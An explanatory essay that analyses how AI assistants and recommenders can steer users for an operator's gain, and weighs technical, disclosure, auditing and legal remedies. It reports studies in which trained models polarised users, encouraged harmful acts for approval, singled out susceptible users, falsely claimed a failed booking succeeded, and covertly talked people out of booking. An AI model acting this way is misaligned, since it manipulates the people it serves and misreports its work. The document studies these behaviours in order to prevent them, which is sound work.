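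Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system can score more by changing the opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The researchers suggest scoring the system by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the score, but showing posts the original user would like still does. The fix works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, without including the effects of posts she has since read. Designers might achieve this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

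Designers can miss a path by leaving a variable out of their diagram. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender that records only clicks can't tell the two apart, but their interests still affect what they click on next, and what they read may change those interests. A diagram that contains only clicks would show no path through anyone's opinions. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that learned by trial and error consistently polarised simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new opinions were then more likely to succeed.

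### Scoring an action as if it had left the person alone

An assistant that aims at an outcome would change its list if the forecast were reversed, but one that only foresees the outcome would not. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train a system not to aim at certain outcomes.

They start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to write down a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. It may be wrong to rank people's beliefs at all, and even if a ranking were possible, we might not trust a company's engineers to write it. State can also be subtle for legal reasons. A trading system's owners know which way they want a share price to move, but deliberately moving it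 may be market manipulation.

Their method, a path-specific objective, has five steps:

1. Divide what the system can affect into delicate parts and everything else.
2. Choose a default action, such as listing the bakeries in random order.
3. Estimate how the delicate parts would develop if the system took the default action.
4. Score each possible action by its effects on everything else, as if the delicate parts had developed in that way.
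5. Train the system to maximise this score.

Ordinary training scores an action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the delicate state that results from the action. A path-specific objective uses *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) instead, where *ā* is the default action. The system then can't raise its score by changing the delicate state.

Applied to Dana, the method could treat her choice of bakery as delicate and a random order as the default. For the assistant with *w* = 0.2, a random order scores 10.05 on average under ordinary training, because she visits each bakery half the time. Putting B first scores 10.08, so training favours it. The path-specific objective is calculated as if she visited each bakery half the time, whatever the assistant shows her. The assistant therefore scores 10.05 whichever bakery it lists first, and gains nothing by steering her.

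The assistant also has nothing to gain from helping her. Putting A first would be worth three cents more to her than a random order, but the assistant would still score 10.05. Losing those three cents is a small loss for removing the motive to steer, but the loss would be large if one of the bakeries were €5 better. Designers could treat only low-stakes choices as delicate, but someone other than the assistant would then have to estimate the stakes. Otherwise the assistant could score higher by getting choices classified as important.

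Treating only Dana's tastes as delicate would keep the assistant more useful. It would then gain nothing by making her fonder of B over the months. But it would still gain from the original steer, which acts on her attention rather than her tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues test the method on a small invented problem. An agent (here a simple program) tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns it 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An agent with ordinary training barges him into the river and takes the short way. The method treats the person's position as delicate and scores the agent as if he were still on the path, so the agent takes the long way round. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to what has happened. Similarly, if Dana took to B by herself, the assistant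 could plan the rest of her afternoon around that.

Even if training removes a system's motive to change someone's beliefs, the system may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

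Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. They had deliberately made preferences unstable in this simulation. They suspect that political beliefs are fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

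Weak preferences are unstable in the sense that accidents can easily move them. Whether this matters depends on how much harm the accident does. A software quirk that puts bakery B first costs Dana only three cents, but if it affects 10 million people, bakery A may close even though no system had any motive to hurt it. Removing motives one system at a time would not prevent this.

The scores are also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure them, because the same event can carry both the influence that should count and the influence that shouldn't. For example, one visit to B earns the operator its euro and may also make Dana fonder of B. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation, but the results then depend on how accurately it models people. Designers also have to draw the causal diagram, observe private things such as preferences, and make the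 moral decision about what is delicate. However, the method doesn't require a definition of manipulation, which Byrnes doubts anyone can give. Designers only have to specify what the system should have no motive to influence.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Every path-specific score depends on a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set it. Designers can simulate what a trustworthy default policy would have done, use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freeze that state at its starting value. Simulating a policy is the most principled, but it requires a good model of the whole situation.

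Using Dana's old habits as the baseline would preserve an even split between A and B, even after she discovered that she loved A's rye loaf. A random order seems fairer, though no one would normally give her a random list. The operator could also declare that listing B first is its default, and then the steering would count as normal and the method would miss what it was meant to prevent. Whoever picks the baseline therefore needs a reason for it other than what it earns.

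In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used baselines differently, to penalize changes in users' preferences rather than remove the motive to cause them. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict, before deployment, how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compared these predictions with two baselines they considered fairly safe: no change at all, and the "natural" shift that would occur if the recommender showed people random items.

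The comparison uses the items people end up choosing. If a recommender turns someone into a fan of conspiracy videos, she now finds engaging what would once have bored or annoyed her. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how engaging the chosen items were by the user's current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had if she had been shown random items.

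In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their natural ones. The penalised version scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Its engagement was 30% lower, a loss they describe as slight but one that an operator whose income depends on engagement would notice. The loss was 14% when they trained the recommenders on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users themselves.

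Carroll and colleagues simulated these users and designed them so that a recommender could gain by changing their preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can work when a recommender has that incentive, but not how often real recommenders change people's tastes. Showing users random items is also an odd stand-in for how their preferences would develop naturally. Without an assistant, shop windows, advertisements and her mother would have shaped Dana's taste in bread.

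*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a newer proposal, limits the change instead of penalizing it. It describes "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline policy, both in a single step and in total. The cap on the total matters for slow changes, like the one that wiped out Dana's preference for A over 33 weeks, because a single-step cap could easily allow each week's tiny shift. Neither cap would stop the original steer, though, since it could cost her three cents on every errand for the rest of her life without changing what she likes.

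### Today's preferences or tomorrow's?

Baselines and penalties partly answer the more general question of whose preferences a system should serve if its actions can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a mathematical model. Ordinary training assumes that one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. In the model, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system can change that state.

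They illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first step scores −100 because he judges it by his original preferences, and each later step scores +100 because by then he likes what he sees. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third on. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

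No one earns a commission, and Bob ends up sincerely satisfied. But satisfying his original preferences and satisfying his later ones require opposite policies, so someone has to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing.

| Objective | How it judges the system | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | The system can gain by changing preferences, as with Bob |
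| Final reward | By the preferences she has at the end | Any change is acceptable if it leaves her pleased |
| Initial reward | By the preferences she had at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
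| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often the only way to comply is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate result alone | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the system may still lead her away from it |
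| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that always serves the preferences someone started with seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant has changed what he wants, but by his original preferences it should keep encouraging him to be a poet, against his current wishes.

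Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward. If someone could identify the right preferences and those preferences led to good results, Carroll and colleagues would have no objection. But identifying them requires a moral judgement. Derek's case also applies, because a system may best serve even the right preferences by changing the person who has them.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, considers only policies that no version of the person would think worse than doing nothing. From these it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. The rule may be far too cautious for an assistant that teaches or gives therapy, since such an assistant is meant to change people. On Dana's bakery trip, it would cost her only the three cents that a helpful order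 could add, even if the assistant could never influence where she went.

But the rule assumes that doing nothing is possible. Carroll and colleagues compare their policies with a system that takes no action, and they acknowledge that "no action" is hard to define in practice. For Dana's list, a random order might again have to stand in for doing nothing.

In their model, a dislike of being influenced shows up only in how a person rates the results. It can't directly represent the version of Dana who finds both bakeries equally good but would give up €0.40 to keep commissions out of her list. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate changes in their own preferences. They also warn that mathematics alone may not settle which objective is right. One can change the story in their examples without changing the numbers or the formal structure, and in some versions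 the influence that seemed sinister in Bob's case looks like an improvement.

### Would a short-sighted system be safer?

Turning a user into a conspiracy theorist benefits a system only after some time, so one possible remedy is to train systems to optimize only for the next step. Carroll and colleagues found that this helps with some kinds of influence but makes others worse. A system with a short planning horizon can't learn a strategy that takes longer than that horizon, or one whose benefits come after it. But its training also leaves out long-term harms. Clickbait gets attention now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will use it where one with a longer horizon would not.

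Looking only one step ahead would do nothing for Dana on a single errand. Listing B first pays the operator the same afternoon.

*MONA* (2025) suggests training a system to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The system gets no credit for a plan whose point the overseer can't see, so it has no reason to learn one. According to *MONA*, this prevents schemes that take many steps but leaves tricks that work in one step, which should be easier to find and fix. An assistant trained this way would have no motive to spend 33 weeks making Dana fonder of B unless the overseer approved of each step, which might happen if the overseer works for the operator and likes the results.

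### What models learn from users' approval

The work on diagrams, penalties and changing preferences is mostly theory and simulations of recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence people when training rewards it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation something like a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with more users.

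Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do harmful things for approval. It encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want encouragement, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

The model could also learn to treat some users differently from others. In one experiment, where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly have changed. Similarly, if 2% of an assistant's customers chose whatever came first on a list, the assistant could learn to rearrange lists only for them and would look honest to almost everyone else.

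The experiment closest to Dana's errand involved booking tickets. The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model screen the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. The model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

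The filter detected the lie but not the steering. We should expect this where little is at stake, because a judge that looks for harm will find almost none in a remark about the weather, and even less in the order in which two bakeries are mentioned. In other settings the filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in all of them. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce it, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made them look safer than they were.

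Williams and colleagues also had one of the models write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the finding suggests that Dana's assistant, if asked why it put B first, could give a sincere-sounding story about her need for a walk.

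Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they acknowledge that one of their settings, in which people had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They think the results still matter if even a small share of real users would reward bad behaviour. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often today's assistants manipulate people. But the incentive to manipulate comes from the feedback, and a more capable model should be better at finding whatever raises its score.

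Developers have meanwhile used real approval signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn "Love" reactions from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. The developers chose this signal partly because it correlated most strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. Users also tended to give Love reactions to encouraging and positive replies. The correlation doesn't show that replies that earn more Love reactions make users stay. But a company that chooses a training signal because it tracks whether people come back has put the user's behaviour inside the formula, as Yudkowsky described.

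*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, concluded that models of user approval are unsuitable as a direct target for this kind of training. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the signal favoured flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. An assistant that learned from such ratings would learn not to ask Dana whether she minds where she buys bread, though asking is the simplest way to find out. The developers kept the signals, but only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This still selects for whatever users reward, though probably less strongly.

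An assistant's motive for steering people may not appear anywhere in its instructions, so developers can't count on finding it by reading them. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models on six tasks and found that merely restating a model's goal as an incentive in words made little difference to manipulation. Incentives that changed the actual payoffs, such as a penalty in a bargaining task, made more difference. Direct instructions can also have large effects, as they did when Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to sell particular books. So an assistant might ignore a line in its instructions saying that the operator earns €1 from bakery B, yet still put B first because months of training had rewarded it for doing so.

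## What can disclosure, consent, chance and auditing do?

Only the operator can retrain its assistant, but other safeguards don't require removing the motive to steer. The operator could tell Dana what it is doing or ask her permission. Alternatively, a random draw could set the order of the list, or auditors could test whether the order depends on who pays.

Any such safeguard has to take very little time. At €12 an hour, the three cents Dana loses on an errand are worth nine seconds of her time, so a safeguard that takes her longer than that costs her more than the steering does.

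### Could the operator defend it in public?

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) endorse the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They give a practical reason, that a government that breaks the rule faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out, and one they consider more important, that a government owes its citizens respect.

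The test takes none of Dana's time, because the operator only has to be willing to disclose what it does, not actually disclose it. But the operator applies the test to itself, and it might honestly pass. Many companies would willingly announce that their partners appear first, and few newspapers would treat three cents as a scandal. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that nudging isn't necessarily acceptable even when it satisfies the principle.

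In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) asks how specific openness about influence has to be. Suppose a government announces that it will fight obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, too briefly for anyone to notice. This discloses the kind of influence being used, which Bovens calls type interference transparency. But viewers can't tell when an image is affecting them, so the policy lacks token interference transparency, or openness about each use. A cafeteria that puts the fruit first doesn't have this problem, because customers can see where the fruit is.

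Bovens thinks nudges "work best in the dark", so he doesn't demand a sign next to the fruit explaining the psychology. He requires only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and its purpose, and blow the whistle if the government went too far. This protects the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them. By contrast, permission to use subliminal images would set no limit on their purpose, and the government might use them to advertise itself before the next election.

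As in the cafeteria, Dana can see what comes first, but she can't see why B heads her list, however watchful she is. The list is on her own phone, where other customers can't compare it with theirs. The more capable assistant, which mentions a rye loaf only on days when she is heading to A, gives her even less to notice. By Bovens's standard, this steering is closer to the case of the carrot-eaters than to that of the fruit. A line about commissions in the terms of service would disclose only the kind of influence, not each use of it.

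De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even for someone who can't easily find out about it. Dana could resist in this way if she were being steered toward something that would leave her worse off, but she can't object to steering she doesn't know about.

### What happens when people are told

Several experiments have tested whether nudges stop working once people know about them. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with answers already ticked, favouring either prolonging life or comfort. Some participants were told about the pre-ticked answers beforehand and others only afterwards. All were told that other people's forms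 had the opposite answers ticked, so they had little reason to take the ticks as a recommendation.

For five specific treatments, such as dialysis, 46.9% of the unwarned participants chose comfort when the form favoured it and 30.2% when it didn't, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The warning gave only partial protection, reducing the difference to about 10 points. When the unwarned participants then learned about the ticks and filled in a blank form, their answers still differed by 11 points depending on which form they had seen first. The ticks didn't change people's firmer preferences about whether they wanted comfort or a longer life in general. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever option the form favoured.

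For *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each in 2016 and asked how much they would contribute to a fund that buys and retires carbon permits. Most saw a button preset to €8. Some of these students also read that the preset might influence their decision, some read that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and some read both. The preset raised contributions, and the messages did not significantly change its effect. With about 43 students in each group, the experiment would probably have detected only a fairly large difference. The version published in 2018 had 498 participants and reached the same conclusion.

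Reviews that combine such studies give a similar picture. *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use* (Bruns and Paunov, 2021) counted 33 cases in which openness made a nudge more effective, 52 in which it made no difference and two in which it made it less effective. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 117 results from 23 publications and found that openness increased the effect on behaviour. An earlier draft, *‘Fear of the Light’*, put the average increase at only 0.04 standard deviations, which the researchers treated as no effect. Of the 114 results in the draft, 103 came from defaults, and almost all the studies involved small or hypothetical stakes. This limits what governments can learn from them but makes them more relevant to Dana.

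One explanation for these results is that people don't take in the disclosures. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in several studies about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the nudge. A disclosure can also act as a second nudge. In one experiment he reviews, the message seemed to influence people more than the default it disclosed. In the study closest to Dana's case, products were listed by carbon footprint, and telling people about the order didn't change its effect.

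Many of these experiments disclosed a purpose that participants might share, such as protecting the climate. David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study that such nudges are free of ethical concerns only if the default is the best option for the person. People might react differently if they learned that a bakery pays to come first, but labelling books as sponsored barely reduced the persuasive chatbot's success in the eBook experiment, which suggests that many wouldn't.

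Suppose a label reduced the steer's effect on Dana by the same proportion as the warning reduced the effect of the ticked answers. B's share of her visits would then rise from 50% to about 67% instead of 80%, and the label would save her 1.3 cents per errand. If she took more than four seconds to read it, her time would be worth more than the money saved. A better argument for the label is that some people mind commissions and can't complain about one they don't know about.

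### Labelling an AI's tactics

Conversation gives an AI system many more ways to steer someone than a form does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to warn people while a chatbot is steering them. In the study, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot had secret instructions to lead them toward something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulating them. Tags then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and named the hidden aim it might serve.

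On a scale from 0 to 100, people moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting without the labels, and 3.3 points with them. The reduction was far larger than in the experiments on defaults, perhaps because people could see from the labels that the chatbot was working against them and which words it was using to do so.

However, these labels were unusually accurate. Smith and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and they took the labels from that plan, which an outsider wouldn't have. When two members of the team tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. If Dana's assistant puts B first out of a habit it learned in training, even the operator may have no plan to read. The experiment also didn't include an honest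 chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much good advice people would reject if a faulty detector flagged it.

The labels also took up people's attention. In interviews before the main experiment, users rarely opened a panel that listed every tactic so far, and they thought repeated warnings could be a burden. Interruptions may be worth it when a chatbot is trying to talk someone into risking her savings, but few people would want them just to learn why one bakery is listed above another.

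### Asking permission

Consent addresses Dana's possible complaint more directly, because it lets her say whether she minds. The simplest form is to ask her every time whether B may pay to come first. If answering takes ten seconds, she loses 3.3 cents' worth of time, slightly more than the steer costs her. With ten small decisions a day, she would spend about ten hours a year answering, worth about €120, to avoid losing €110. She would probably stop reading the questions after a few days, and her answers would then be poor evidence of what she wants.

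A user may also not want to be asked. Sunstein, who compared active choosing with defaults in the first issue of Behavioral Science & Policy (2015), has argued that people sometimes choose not to choose, and that making them decide anyway overrides that choice. Someone who installs an assistant to plan her errands has made such a choice, so asking her to decide about each errand would be an odd way to protect her autonomy.

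Dana could instead give standing permission for whole kinds of decision, allowing paid placement for bread and batteries but not for doctors or news. If this took her a minute, she would use €0.20 worth of time, about what she loses to the steer in seven weeks. But the same kind of decision can matter more on some occasions than on others. In the case where her old friend owns bakery A, buying bread matters more to her than buying batteries. The permission could lapse whenever the assistant sees signs that a choice is important to her, but she would then be relying on the assistant to notice them.

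The operator could also pay Dana for permission to steer her, and her answer would help show what she cares about. If she cares only about bread and money, she should accept an offer of 5 cents per errand, because the steering costs her 3 cents. If she would give up 40 cents to keep commissions out of her list, she will refuse. The operator can't profitably offer enough to change her mind, since it gains only 30 cents per errand from steering her.

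The operator can influence these answers too. If the permission box is already ticked when Dana first sees it, she may leave it ticked for the same reasons she takes the first item on a list. According to *Transparent by choice*, people are more likely to go along with a digital default when whoever set it discloses its purpose. A frank explanation could therefore lead more people to agree, whether or not they understand what they are agreeing to.

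Delegation goes further than standing permission. Dana would let the assistant decide how to run her errands, including how to order the list. She would keep the right to take them back. Bovens thinks that if people choose a partner who nudges them, or a job at a company that openly calls itself paternalistic, they have little to object to when they find the healthy food at the front of the fridge. But these people know roughly what the partner or the company is trying to achieve. For Dana's delegation to work the same way, she would have to know about the commission.

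Her right to revoke it protects her only if she learns something that would make her want to. She is unlikely to notice three cents. And if months of steering have led her to prefer B, she may see no reason to change anything even after she finds out.

Some influence may work even on people who fully understand it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for social robots, which use smiles, eye contact and hesitation to get people to treat them like living things. People form attachments to film characters they know don't exist, and may be just as unable to resist a robot they know is a machine. In one experiment the paper cites, a robot that used a script adapted to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. If people can't act on what they know about an influence, disclosing it gives them little control over it. The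 worry is smaller for an assistant that only writes lists, because people seem to react more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen.

### Drawing lots

If the two bakeries are about equally good for Dana, the assistant could list them in random order. The operator's interests would then not affect the order, and nobody would have to ask her anything. The assistant would need to make a separate draw for each customer, so that the advantage of being listed first evens out across customers.

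Someone has to set the width, which is the largest difference between options that still counts as a tie. If neither bakery is better for a customer by more than the width, the assistant draws lots to decide which to list first. Otherwise it lists the better one first. Suppose customers' preferences are spread evenly from €1 in favour of A to €1 in favour of B, and that being listed first raises a bakery's share of any customer's visits from 50% to 80%.

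With a width of ten cents, a tenth of the customers get a random list. Their preferences average five cents, so they each lose 0.3 × €0.05 = 1.5 cents per errand compared with having their favourite listed first. Averaged over all customers, the loss is 0.15 cents. Doubling the width gives twice as many customers a random list and doubles what each of them loses, so the average loss rises to 0.6 cents. In general, the average loss is €0.15 × *w*², where *w* is the width in euros. At a width of €1, every list is random and the average loss is 15 cents.

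A narrow width therefore costs customers almost nothing, but it may not protect many of them. For example, an assistant that gains by steering anyone who prefers A by less than twenty cents would still steer half of these people at a width of ten cents. To protect them all, the width has to match what the assistant could gain by steering, which may be more than people would consider trivial. For the lender that pays €1,000 per mortgage, the width would have to be €200, and few borrowers would want a coin toss to decide whether they hear first about a loan that is €200 better.

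The operator shouldn't set the width alone, because randomly ordered lists send half the customers to B. If most people preferred A by €2, calling that a near-tie would bring B many extra visits. When she installs the assistant, Dana could set the width herself by saying how much better one shop has to be before she wants it listed first.

Even with a fixed width, the assistant or its operator could get around the draw in several ways. The assistant estimates how much Dana would like each bakery, so it could avoid the draw by estimating that she prefers B by eleven cents. The operator could enter three branches of B against one of A, giving B three chances in four of coming first. Or the assistant could draw fairly and then describe B more warmly than A. The wording may matter most, as it did for the eBook readers. So the estimate should come from a system that gains nothing from the result,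 and the assistant should describe both bakeries with equal warmth.

A random draw also suits only some of the people who seem not to care. If Dana is torn between her friend and the former prisoners, the assistant should ask her, because a choice like that is worth ten seconds of her time.

### Swapping who pays

Auditors can test whether the commission affects the advice by changing which bakery pays it. They have A pay the €1 per visit instead of B, keep everything else the same, and check whether A moves to the top of the list. If the assistant had put B first for Dana's sake, B would stay first.

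If the assistant always lists the paying bakery first, a few swaps are enough to show it. When it steers people through remarks and timing, the lists may reveal nothing, and the auditors have to look at where customers go. They could compare B's share of visits when B pays with its share when nobody does. To detect a change from a share of *p*₁ to a share of *p*₂, they need about this many choices in each arm, meaning under each arrangement:

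*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For Dana's steer, from 50% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.09, or about 36 choices per arm.

The table compares how long it would take to collect enough choices from Dana alone, at one errand a week, and from 10 million users whose errands are spread evenly over the week.

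| Comparison | B's share in each arm | Choices per arm | Dana alone | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steer: B pays, or nobody does | 80% and 50% | 36 | 17 months | 4 seconds |
| Faint steer: B pays, or nobody does | 52% and 50% | 9,800 | Over 370 years | 20 minutes |
| Faint steer: B pays, or A does | 52% and 48% | 2,450 | 94 years | 5 minutes |
| Strong steer on 2% of users: B pays, or nobody does | 50.6% and 50% | 109,000 | Not applicable | Under 4 hours |

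Dana can't detect a faint steer from her own errands, and she could detect the strong one only if her tastes stayed the same for 17 months. She also can't change who pays. Someone with everyone's records can detect even the faint steer almost immediately. Making the other bakery pay, instead of stopping payments, doubles the difference between the arms, so only a quarter as many choices are needed.

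The last row is for an assistant that, like the model Williams and colleagues trained, singles out the 2% of users who respond to steering. Auditors who averaged over all users would need far more data, though still much less than a week's data. If they knew which users to look at, 36 choices per arm would again be enough.

With this much data, auditors will also find differences that are due to chance. If they test 1,000 kinds of errand at 95% confidence, about 50 will look suspicious even if the assistant steers nobody. They should repeat the suspicious tests on new data before accusing anyone.

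A more serious problem is that a swap can miss a habit the assistant learned in training. If the auditors tell the finished system that A now pays, the list may not change, and they would wrongly conclude that the commission had no influence. To find the habit, they could train two versions, with the payments swapped in one, and compare them, but this would be expensive. They could also compare towns where A's chain pays with similar towns where B's does, though the towns might differ in other ways.

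Random draws make some of this easier. A fair draw puts B first half the time, so auditors can compare the assistant's record with that known figure instead of collecting data on a second group for comparison. With about 4,900 draws, they can detect that B comes first 52% of the time. They can also use the draws to see how customers behave when each bakery comes first, which gives them a baseline even for users who have only seen the assistant's lists.

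Auditors without access to the operator's logs could set up test accounts and compare the lists they receive. But that would show only how the assistant treats customers who look like the test accounts, and the assistant might learn to recognise those accounts. To measure what happens to real customers, auditors need the logs, and an operator that earns €3 million a week from the steering has little reason to hand them over unless the law requires it.

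## What do laws and developers' own rules forbid?

A law could require the operator to open its logs to auditors, or forbid the steering outright. Hardly any laws were written for assistants like Dana's, but several could apply to a hidden commission. They differ mainly in whether anyone has to show that she lost much because of it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban that month. They are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they indicate how regulators are likely to apply it. According to the guidelines, a system falls under the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

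1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

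The operator clearly uses an AI system. Its technique probably counts as manipulative, because the Commission includes methods that exploit biases or "situational factors", and the assistant brings up the trip when Dana is least attentive. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

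Manipulation can be forbidden even if nobody intends it. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or because those techniques earn good ratings from people. So the operator couldn't defend itself by saying the software found the profitable order on its own, although that defence works under several philosophical accounts of manipulation. The guidelines are more lenient when the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

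A regulator might decide either way on whether the steer distorts Dana's behaviour enough. The Commission requires a substantial effect on her ability to decide, not a minor influence. The steer changes where she goes on three errands in ten. She also doesn't know that the list is affecting her, and under the guidelines, an informed decision includes knowing how a system may affect one's behaviour. But she can still compare the bakeries as well as before.

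The case almost certainly fails the Act's requirement of significant harm. The Act doesn't define the term, and *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls it ambiguous. The Commission's guidelines list factors to consider, including how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how many people it affects. But they also require the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". The steer costs 10 million users a total of €15.6 million a year, but the average user loses only €1.56, and on this reading no number of users would make that enough.

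The ban also covers harm to third parties, so a complaint about harm to someone other than Dana might have a better chance. The owner of bakery A could lose her livelihood, and the operator could have foreseen it. But every successful advertisement takes customers from a competitor, and the Commission regards ordinary advertising as legitimate. A customer with a severe allergy to B's bread would have a stronger case. A mild reaction wouldn't count, since the guidelines treat bruises and temporary discomfort as minor harms.

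Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not cover tiredness late in the afternoon. This ban also requires significant harm.

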